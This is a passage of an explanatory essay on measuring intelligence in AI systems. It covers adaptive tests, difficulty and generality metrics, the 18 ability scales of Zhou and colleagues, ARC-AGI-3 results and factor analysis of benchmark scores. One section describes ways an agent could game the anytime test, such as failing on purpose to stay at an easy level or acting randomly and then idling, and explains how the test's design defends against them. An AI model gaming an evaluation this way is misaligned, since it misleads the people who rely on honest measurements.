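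Take two machines with two buttons each. On one, a light comes on above a button in each of 100 rounds, in an irregular order, and pressing the lit button earns a reward. The other has no lights and rewards an irregular list of 20 presses, which repeats. With invented but plausible lengths, the two measures disagree:

| | Shortest program for the environment | Simplest policy that does well |
|---|---|---|
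| Lights | 120 bits, mostly the stored order | 8 bits: press the lit button |
| Hidden list | 40 bits | 30 bits: the list itself |

The machine with lights is three times as complex as the other, but it is much easier. Someone who wrote policies by tossing coins would produce a particular 8-bit policy once in 256 attempts, and a particular 30-bit policy about once in a billion. A policy that learns the list by trial and error would also count, and it would be shorter than the list if the list were long enough.

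The length of the simplest good policy is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Two environments might both have a simplest good policy of 10 bits, but 300 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit policies might succeed in the first and just one in the second. A random search would succeed after three or four attempts in the first and after about a thousand in the second. Hernández-Orallo therefore looks at the whole distribution of rewards over policies. He tried the method on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a simple local rule, with agents placed among the cells. The environments differed both in difficulty and in how well they separated good policies from bad ones.

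A good measure of difficulty must count a policy's running time as well as its length, as Kt does for strings. In Go, for example, a short program can play perfectly by searching every line of play, but it would take far too long to choose its first move.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty calculated from theory can match what people experience. Hernández-Orallo reports that a variant of Kt accurately captured how hard people found the letter series in the C-test. Difficulty has been harder to estimate for interactive tasks, and he calls the approximation used in the tests built on Λ unsatisfactory. The method also needs a language for writing policies, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing a reference machine. For example, a baby can recognise a face, but a program that does so is very long in any ordinary language.

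### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test of 2010 uses difficulty to decide what to ask next. Psychologists already had computerised adaptive tests, which give harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. Those tests start at a middling level and take the difficulty of each question from the results of earlier test-takers. The anytime test can do neither, because the examiner may know nothing about the agent, so it starts at the bottom and calculates complexity from theory. Its algorithm works as follows:

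1. Set the complexity level ξ to 1 and the time limit to one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment, both balanced and reward-sensitive, with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent play until the time runs out, and calculate its average reward R, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Change the level from ξ to ξ + ξ · R/2.
5. Make the time limit half as long again.
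6. Go back to step 2, or stop and report the average of R over all the environments so far.

A perfect reward raises the level by half and the worst possible reward halves it. Here is part of an invented session:

| Environment | Time limit | Level | Average reward | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41st | 11 seconds | 8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 42nd | 17 seconds | 10 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 43rd | 25 seconds | 12 | −0.25 | 10.5 |
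| 44th | 37 seconds | 10.5 | 0.2 | 11.55 |

The growing time limit is meant to find the agent's pace. The first 35 environments take less than three seconds altogether, so a slow agent wastes little time on them, but it does lose points. A person who needs four seconds per action cannot act in the first 38 environments and scores 0 in each. In a test of 50 environments, which takes about 21 minutes, a person who averages 0.8 in the remaining 12 gets a final score of 12 × 0.8 / 50, or about 0.19, while a program that averages 0.8 from the start scores 0.8.

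Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want speed to count, but they also offer a version of their test that limits the number of steps instead of the time. They suggest giving an unknown agent both versions. If it does badly on the timed version and well on the other, it is slow but intelligent.

The algorithm also has to resist cheating. An agent could do very well at an easy level, fail narrowly to be sent back down, and repeat this indefinitely for an average reward of about 0.5. Step 4 lowers that average to 1/6, because a perfect reward makes the level 1.5 times as high and only a reward of −2/3 returns it to its earlier value. An agent could also act quickly and at random until its rewards happen to be good, and then stop. To prevent this, the test ignores the latest rewards of an agent that goes idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first two seconds of a ten-second limit and then rests, only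 the first two moves count.

The test's final score is harder to defend. An ordinary adaptive test scores people by the level they reach, but this one uses the average reward. Suppose one agent settles at complexity 5 and another at 20, each where its gains and losses roughly cancel. Both then earn close to 0, and the longer the test runs, the more alike their scores become. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect that capable agents will not settle like this, because very complex environments contain many simple patterns, and an agent that exploits some of them will always do a little better than chance. They acknowledge that this still has to be confirmed for their measure of complexity. If they are wrong, the level reached would be a better score than the average reward, but they did not intend to use it as one.

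Researchers have tried several parts of the design separately, such as graded complexity in the C-test and balanced environments in Λone. Λone had no adaptive loop, but in 2012 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they were addressing this and other gaps with new prototypes, some still under development.

An adaptive test might have given people more chance to outscore Q-learning, because the exercises would have kept getting harder for whichever of them was succeeding. But the exercises would still have required the same abilities. Longer patterns would have tested memory for arbitrary moves, which the participants already found difficult, so people might well have reached their limit before Q-learning did.

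### Curves instead of averages

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe asked whether an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above it is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at all levels. An examiner cannot answer this from a single average. To tell the two agents apart, the examiner needs a response curve, which plots success against difficulty.

Psychologists usually draw such curves for questions. In a common model from item response theory, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

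p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b the difficulty of the question, c the chance of guessing right, and a controls how steeply success rises with ability. For a question with four options, c is 0.25, and someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success. Keeping the agent fixed and varying the difficulty gives a curve for that agent.

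The invented agents below have the same average but very different curves.

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

If an agent's level is the highest difficulty at which it succeeds at least half the time, A's level is 3 and B's is 5. But A is more general, because it succeeds at almost every task up to its level, while B fails two in five easy tasks.

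The generality metric, which dates from 2021, turns this difference into a number. If ψ(h) is an agent's rate of success at difficulty h, the metric separates capability from spread:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. If an agent has a difficulty limit on each kind of task, below which it succeeds and above which it fails, its capability is the average of those limits and its spread is their standard deviation. A's limit is 2 on a fifth of the tasks, 3 on three-fifths and 4 on the rest, so its capability is 3 and its spread is √0.4, or about 0.63. B's limit is 5 on three-fifths of the tasks and 0 on the others, so its capability is also 3, but its spread is √6, or about 2.45. A's generality is therefore about 1.6 and B's about 0.4. Unlike an IQ, these numbers don't depend on how other agents did.

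The data for the metric came from people, other animals and AI systems, and included perceptual mazes, letter series, object recognition and memory for odours. Capability and generality were separable, both among individuals and between groups. Some very specialised individuals had high capability, and some general ones had low capability. The most capable groups were rarely less general by this metric, although psychologists have often found that different mental abilities correlate less strongly among people with high IQs, which might suggest lower generality in those groups.

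An agent's generality score depends on how difficulty is measured. Suppose B is a program that multiplies long numbers instantly but cannot tell a mug from a bowl. If difficulty reflects human experience, B fails easy tasks and passes hard ones, so its generality is low. If difficulty instead reflected what is hard for programs, B's results might form a steep curve like A's, and people's results might look uneven. A low generality score can therefore mean that the agent is specialised or that the examiner has ordered the tasks wrongly for that agent.

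### Eighteen scales of demand

A single order of difficulty may not suit every agent, so an examiner can rate each task separately on each ability it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. A separate number gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

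Each scale runs from 0, meaning the task does not require the ability, to 5 or more. The rubric for each level includes three examples. In one well-known task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had the language model GPT-4o rate all of them, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, they had five people rate a sample of the items separately and then agree on a level. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the agreed ones at between 0.75 and 0.94 on every scale, with an average of 0.86.

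The ratings showed that some benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most other abilities. Several benchmarks on reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Most benchmarks required no understanding of other minds. In Messick's terms, these are cases of construct-irrelevant variance and construct under-representation. Researchers can use the ratings to find them before any model takes the test.

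The scale for the amount of work has a similar use. Getting ten simple additions right to earn a mark is harder than getting one right, but it requires no more skill with numbers. The scale for unusualness helps identify success that may come from having seen similar tasks in training.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level and fit a smooth curve. At level 3, for example, they use only items on which no other demand is above 3, so that a failure is more likely to be due to a lack of the ability being measured. The model's ability score is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

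An ability measured this way is more stable than an average. The Llama model answered 62% of the items behind that curve correctly. If someone added 500 more copies of each level-5 item, the model's average would drop below 40%, but the curve and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, notes that one model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones. Researchers who used only the undemanding tests and those who used only the demanding ones would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason.

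The 18 abilities form a profile that can be compared with the demands of a new task. In Zhou and colleagues' simplest example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because the task needs twice as much of the second ability as the system has. Across 15 language models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better in logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, although only about 300 items tested the last of these.

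Ability estimates at the top of the range are less certain than they look. The best models still succeeded on many level-5 items, so the data don't show the level at which their success rate would fall to half. Zhou and colleagues fixed the lower end of each curve by assuming a success rate of 0 at level 20, and gave that assumption half the total weight in the fit. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on an assumption about tasks that nobody had set. The even-chance level alone also hides the difference between agents like A and B, which shows in the steepness of their curves.

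### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model. It used an item's 18 ratings and the chance that a guess would be wrong to estimate how likely the model was to get the item right. They judged the predictors by how often they gave a higher probability to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5 on this measure, as would predictions based only on the model's average score.

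On new items from familiar tasks, the rating-based predictors averaged 0.84. A language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to make the same predictions from the question text did equally well, but it took 300 hours of computing, compared with four seconds for the rating-based predictors. On tasks missing from the training data, the rating-based predictors scored slightly higher, 0.81 to 0.79. When whole benchmarks were missing, they fell to 0.75 and the alternatives did much worse. The predicted probabilities were also accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

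The fall on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which now lead the field. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult items and gaps in the combinations of demands that the benchmarks covered. This explanation is plausible, and harder items would help test it.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Nature* under the same title. Microsoft's summary of that version reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This may not be an improvement on the 2025 results. The 2025 figure for GPT-4o on familiar tasks was 0.88 on the ranking measure, which is not the percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the items correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

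### What the predictions support

The scales come from a list of 14 abilities that researchers drew from human psychology, the study of animal minds and AI. Zhou and colleagues dropped some and split others. For example, they consider working memory and processing speed not very informative about machines, although both matter a great deal in people. These are sensible decisions, but other researchers could have made different ones. Zhou and colleagues accept that the levels have no ground truth and do not treat human ratings as a gold standard. For support, they look at whether people can understand the scales and whether the ratings predict results.

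Successful prediction is evidence that the ratings capture something important about the items. It is weaker evidence about the abilities, because each predictor in the 2025 version learned directly from a model's past results which ratings went with failure, without using the ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set. The predictions therefore cannot show that there are 18 abilities rather than six, or that the scales are named correctly. Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test could predict sweating palms whether it measured anxiety or ambition. Similarly, a rating for "logical reasoning" could predict failure because items with high ratings tend to be long, unusual and hard in several ways.

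For some purposes, the ratings can be useful even if they have the wrong names. A company that wants to know whether a model will handle a task needs only the prediction. *Scales++*, a follow-up from October 2025, uses 16 of the ratings to select small subsets of large benchmarks, which makes testing cheaper.

A claim that the profile explains a model's failures needs a stricter check. Researchers could change only one demand in a set of items, for instance by adding another character with a false belief to a story while keeping its length, vocabulary and logic as similar as possible. If the claim is true, models with low ability on that scale should begin to fail, and models that are weak only on other scales should not. This result would be the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues require.

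Even if the 18 abilities passed every check of this kind, the profile would not put all agents on one scale. If one agent is better at logic and another at understanding people, someone has to decide how much each ability counts before either can rank higher overall. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the co-authors, describes the abilities as "general (universal)", but the first version of the rubrics covers only text, so neither a crow nor a Q-learning agent could take the tests. The scale for the amount of work is also based on the time a competent person would need.

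## ARC-AGI-3 and what a gap between people and machines proves

In 2011 people and a simple learning program tied on a test that should have separated them. By contrast, when ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later a model scored 100%. Even if a tie counts against a test, a wide gap is much weaker evidence in its favour than it seems.

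### Intelligence as efficient learning

The test grew out of a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows or can do before it starts), its experience and the difficulty of generalising. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates this as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

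Skill is therefore only the product of intelligence. Sanghi's IQ-test program was skilled at number series but had acquired none of that skill itself, so it deserves no credit under Chollet's definition. Υ, the universal intelligence measure, adds up rewards without deducting for answers a programmer built in. It penalises slow learning only where it reduces reward. Suppose two agents both learn to win a game nine times out of ten, one after 50 moves and the other after 5,000. Chollet would call the first more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. If the first had studied the rules beforehand, its faster learning would no longer settle which was more intelligent.

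Υ covers every computable environment, whereas Chollet ties intelligence to a particular range of tasks and wants to compare AI with people on tasks that rest on similar prior knowledge. He thereby avoids the dispute over reference machines but gives up the aim of testing any agent at all. Some also find his definition too narrow. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The definition might miss, for example, the intelligence of a slow learner who eventually understands a subject better than anyone else.

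### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the goal is. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). Another 110 games are secret, half of them for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The secret games are harder and include mechanics that aren't in the public ones.

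The designers wanted every game to be new, and checked this by comparing program lengths. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar. The rule is rather lenient. Two games whose 100-line solutions share 80 lines would still pass, because a program solving both would have 120 lines, only 40% fewer than 200.

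The games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and symmetries, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. Designers may not use words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". ARC-AGI-3 also relies on a sense of direction, which Λone's designers had tried to remove, and on much else that people bring to a new game. Because it depends on these human-like priors, it is not universal in the formal sense. An agent that had never encountered a solid object would have to learn that objects are solid within the few dozen moves a person needs for the whole level.

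### What 1% and 100% mean

For each completed level, an agent that needs at least as many actions as the human baseline scores

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the agent's. Twice as many actions as the baseline gives 25%, and ten times as many gives 1%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra, up to a limit. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves in the game count. Later levels weigh more, so in a five-level game the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that completes three of the five levels with twice the baseline actions scores

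(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 0.10

or 10%, despite finishing more than half of the levels. The ARC Prize Foundation also stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that only just completed the first level of every such game, and nothing more, would score about 0.3%. The launch scores of 0.1% to 0.5% were very poor, but they don't prove that the models learned nothing.

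The human figure of 100% needs equally careful interpretation. The Foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public, with ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two of them solved all of it. So some people can solve each game, but not necessarily everyone. A game that each person had only a 20% chance of solving would still pass this check 62% of the time. Many games had six or more successes. The baseline h is the median among people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't affect it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

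### How the gap closed

There are two official ways to run a model on the secret games. In the standard setup, every model uses the same plain interface and keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The "provider adapter" uses features supplied by the model's developer to preserve its private reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it grows long. The latest figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the earlier ones come from the test's organisers.

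| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but it must be the adapter, given the model's lower standard score.

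The simplest reading is that models were much worse than people at learning unfamiliar games and then improved. Scores on the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. The organisers attribute Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The organisers had predicted that models would still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games, and they say this prediction was wrong.

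GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% fits this reading badly, because the model had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics. Either learning a small game requires something different from mathematical reasoning, or the score understated the model's ability. Tests on other kinds of unfamiliar tasks would provide better support. If the models that improved at these games also learned an invented card game or an unfamiliar laboratory instrument faster than their predecessors did, the likely cause would be a general ability to learn.

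Efficiency can also be measured by cost instead of actions. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human tester received about $13 per game attempted and another $5 for solving it. On cost, people were still ahead by a factor of nearly twenty.

### Format, practice and memory

People saw each frame as a coloured picture, whereas the models received it as text, with 4,096 characters for the grid alone. If this unfamiliar format had held the models back, a few trivial practice games in the same format should have raised their scores. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks the format was not the obstacle. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with extra software from researchers at Duke University, although the frames arrived in the same format both times. This is good evidence that the model could cope with the format. The format may still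 have hindered it, though, because the software let it write code to extract what it needed from its record of the game. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

Training aimed at such games is harder to rule out. The Foundation believes it affected the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the tests' usual number code for colours, although the instructions never mentioned that code. Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can still generate thousands of similar games for practice, and an outsider cannot easily check whether this has happened. Preparation can be very effective, since the winner of the 2026 competition, where teams build systems specifically for these games,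 scored 72.56%.

Under Chollet's definition, such practice counts as experience, so the same skill earns less credit, but the scoring formula has no term for experience before the test. Testing a model on new games with a different look and different controls, written after its training ended, would help show how general its skill is. A collapse in its score would suggest narrow practice, while a small fall would suggest that any practice had taught it something general.

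The best-documented influence on scores is the software around the model. Bigio and Sanders found that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 frames. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This narrowed the gap with their estimate for the average human tester from 35 points to 10. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the organisers' own runs of Astra later showed an effect at least as large.

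Software alone cannot explain the rise within the standard setup, but models may have become better at working under its restrictions. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as unusually precise, with a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans. Oddly, Astra scored higher in the standard setup with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), while with the adapter it never scored below 96.7%. Perhaps a model that does no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which it keeps, in which case the standard score partly measures note-taking.

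Running the March 2026 models with adapters would show how much of the launch gap was due to memory. If Opus 4.6 rose to 40%, the setup would account for most of its deficit against the average tester, but if it stayed near 1%, the setup would explain very little.

### Which parts belong to the agent?

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores are 30 points apart. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the model with its reasoning kept and the model with its reasoning erased are different functions, so they are two agents and can have different scores. The question "How intelligent is GPT-6.2 Astra?" therefore has no answer until someone decides which agent the name refers to. That decision also changes the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard setup but trails it by about two with adapters.

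The adapter is the better match for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The standard setup is meant for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but The Decoder reports an argument over whether the organisers had used an older interface for OpenAI's model, without features that the interface for Claude already had.

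Some of what raises the score comes from outside the agent. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own programs, and pointed out that the human testers had no such tool. The Duke software contained strategies from researchers who had studied some of the public games. In the most extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so any intelligence that score reflects belongs to the human players.

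A reasonable rule is to include a component if it existed before anyone adapted it to the test and works unchanged on other tasks. This rule includes memory but excludes a recording of the answers. It also includes a code interpreter, but then people should have one too.

### From a gap to validity

A gap between people and machines can arise from any of the many differences between them, including memory, eyesight and practice. The way ARC-AGI-3 was designed also made a gap nearly certain. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states the aim of the series as tasks "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the designers sent back any game that fewer than two of ten people could solve. To use invented figures, if a valid test made this way has a 95% chance of showing a gap at launch and an invalid one has a 90% chance, someone who was 50% confident that the test was valid should be only 51% confident after seeing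 the gap. A tie would have lowered their confidence to 33%. These figures show why the tie of 2011 was more informative than the gap of 2026.

Early comparisons between machines also gave reason to doubt the test's validity. The winning program in a 2025 preview scored 12.58%. It was a small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that learned which actions changed the picture and then tried many of them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) contrasts this with the more than 1,200 people who played the preview games, mostly with success. The network's score was also about 25 times that of the best language model at launch. The games were different, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but few people would conclude that the small network was the more intelligent system.

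The closing of the gap doesn't count against the test either. There was an independent reason to expect people to beat Q-learning, since a person can carry out the algorithm by hand. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect people to beat the models of late 2026, one of which, as Faisal notes, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A valid intelligence test should separate two groups for as long as they differ in intelligence, and no longer, unlike a CAPTCHA, which has to keep people ahead of machines however intelligent the machines become.

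The ARC Prize Foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, and accepts that this gap changes over time. A successor, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether AI can invent new ideas. Replacing each test once machines master it is a sensible way to find out what they still can't do.

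## What correlations among test scores can show

The gap between people and machines at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was a single difference between two groups. Correlations draw on more evidence because they use many agents' scores on several tests. An examiner can check whether agents who do well on one test also do well on the others, and whether the pattern fits what the tests are supposed to measure.

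### Four tests of two abilities

Imagine that 200 programs take four tests. Two should measure memory and two should measure planning, and each ability has one test set in a maze and one in a card game. The invented correlations are:

| | Memory, maze | Memory, cards | Planning, maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, cards | 0.60 | | |
| Planning, maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | |
| Planning, cards | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

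Tests of the same ability correlate at 0.60 even though they use different games, which is convergent evidence. Tests of different abilities correlate less, at 0.35 when they share a game and 0.20 when they share nothing obvious, which is discriminant evidence. A simple model reproduces all six correlations among the four tests. In this model, 20% of the variation in each test's scores comes from something that helps on all four tests, 40% from the ability the test is named for, 15% from skill at that game, and 25% from luck and everything else.

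If the figures of 0.60 and 0.35 were swapped, the tests would mostly measure skill at mazes and skill at cards, regardless of what they were called. An examiner with only the two maze tests could not discover this. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore proposed in 1959 measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and in some cases the only evidence was an argument that the tasks were realistic. Just 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others on a similar subject, which is the minimum for convergent evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but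 the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. The reviewers' judgements are approximate, since pairs who read the same articles agreed only moderately.

### The general factor in people

With dozens of tests, a table of correlations becomes hard to read. Factor analysis summarises it by looking for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations. With a single factor g, the model for test i is

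scoreᵢ = λᵢ · g + eᵢ

Here λᵢ is the test's loading, which says how strongly its scores depend on the factor, and eᵢ covers everything peculiar to that test. If all scores have a standard deviation of 1, the model implies that two tests correlate at the product of their loadings:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ · λⱼ

Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on the general factor should correlate at 0.56, 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, the products of each pair of loadings. The model predicts six correlations from four loadings, so data can contradict it. If the last two tests correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.30, they would have to share something besides the general factor. The factor explains a share of each test's variation equal to the square of its loading, which averages about 44% here.

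That is close to what psychologists find in people. Different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor explains 40–50% of the variation, according to figures collected in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Charles Spearman first described the pattern in 1904, and researchers have since found it in many human cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

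The cause of this well-established pattern is uncertain. Spearman thought that people differ in one general ability. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that many small, unrelated abilities could produce the same correlations. If there were 100 independent abilities and each test drew on a random 50, any two tests would share about 25 and so correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though nobody had a general ability. A general factor therefore does not establish the kind of common cause that Borsboom and colleagues require.

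### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern among language models. In March 2024 they downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were slight variations on one another, so they kept 591 that seemed reasonably distinct. They used 12 tests covering reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

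Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. The researchers had also expected four narrower factors, one for each kind of test, but a model with those factors did not produce a usable solution. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge.

Some of the difference from people comes from the choice of tests. All 12 were in text, and none involved spatial reasoning. Verbal tests correlate more strongly in people too, at 0.55 to 0.60. Three of the 12 drew on the same set of elementary mathematics questions, and three composites of general and specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test.

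The tests of models were also longer and more reliable, which raises correlations because less of each score is noise. This probably explains only part of the difference. Subtests of a standard human intelligence test have a reliability of about 0.88, and dividing a correlation of 0.475 by that to correct for noise gives 0.54. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the models' average correlation was still 0.63.

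Gignac had argued elsewhere that intelligence shows in how well a system handles new tasks, while success at familiar ones is achievement. A pupil with more schooling tends to do better in every subject, and a model trained on more text may do better on every benchmark for the same reason. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or achievement. Their correlations could not show which it was, because all the tests would correlate under either explanation.

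### Correlations belong to a population

Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that a correlation between tests depends on both the tests and the test-takers. Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. The general factor can therefore look much stronger in one group than in another even if the tests stay the same.

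Mixing groups can even create a factor that is absent within each group. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of old and new programs, and two tests are uncorrelated within each group. If the new programs score two standard deviations higher on both tests, the correlation across all the programs is 0.5. Universal tests are especially prone to this problem. A sample of people, rats and randomly acting programs would yield a strong general factor on almost any tasks at which people do best and those programs do worst, even tasks that people had rehearsed.

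Copies of the same model make correlations look more precise than they are. If a researcher enters every model ten times, the correlations stay the same but look about three times as precise. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so near-duplicates did not produce their factor. But the models are not independent even without duplicates, because developers use similar designs and train on much the same text. When a developer's budget grows, its next model usually trains on more mathematics and more history, so scores in the two subjects would rise together even if learning one did not help with the other.

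### Does the factor measure size?

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Ilić and Gignac found that size correlated at 0.54 with their general factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had earlier extracted three factors from the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, and Kearns notes that the factor explaining the most variation correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. Size is a design setting with no equivalent in people, and Kearns suspected that these studies had measured it unintentionally.

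Statisticians can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how two measures x and y would correlate among cases with the same value of z:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) · (1 − r(yz)²))

If children's shoe size and reading score each correlate at 0.8 with age, and at 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for age is zero, so age explains all of the correlation between them. If two tests of language models also correlate at 0.64, but each correlates at only 0.55 with model size, their partial correlation controlling for size is 0.48, so size explains only part of the correlation.

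Kearns obtained the same two figures from real data, the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions about subjects such as sarcasm, geometric shapes and the order of events. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Most of the shared variation therefore has a source other than size, although that source could be training data or computing power, which a parameter count does not capture.

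Kearns drew a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is an illusion caused by size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation. In Kearns's own model, which accounts for size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But this model also rescales the scores to adjust for guessing and the 100% maximum. With rescaled scores and no information about size, the two largest factors still explained 41% and 37%, so the rescaling alone was enough to split the dominant factor.

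It is also debatable whether researchers should control for size at all. Controlling for age makes sense when somebody claims that feet measure reading, but a psychologist who wants to know whether ten-year-olds reason better than five-year-olds would be removing the growth that the test should detect. Similarly, if larger models are more intelligent because they are larger, controlling for size removes some of the differences in intelligence. A correlation that survives the control shows that the tests share more than size, but if the correlation disappears, the tests may still have been measuring something besides size.

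### One capability or several?

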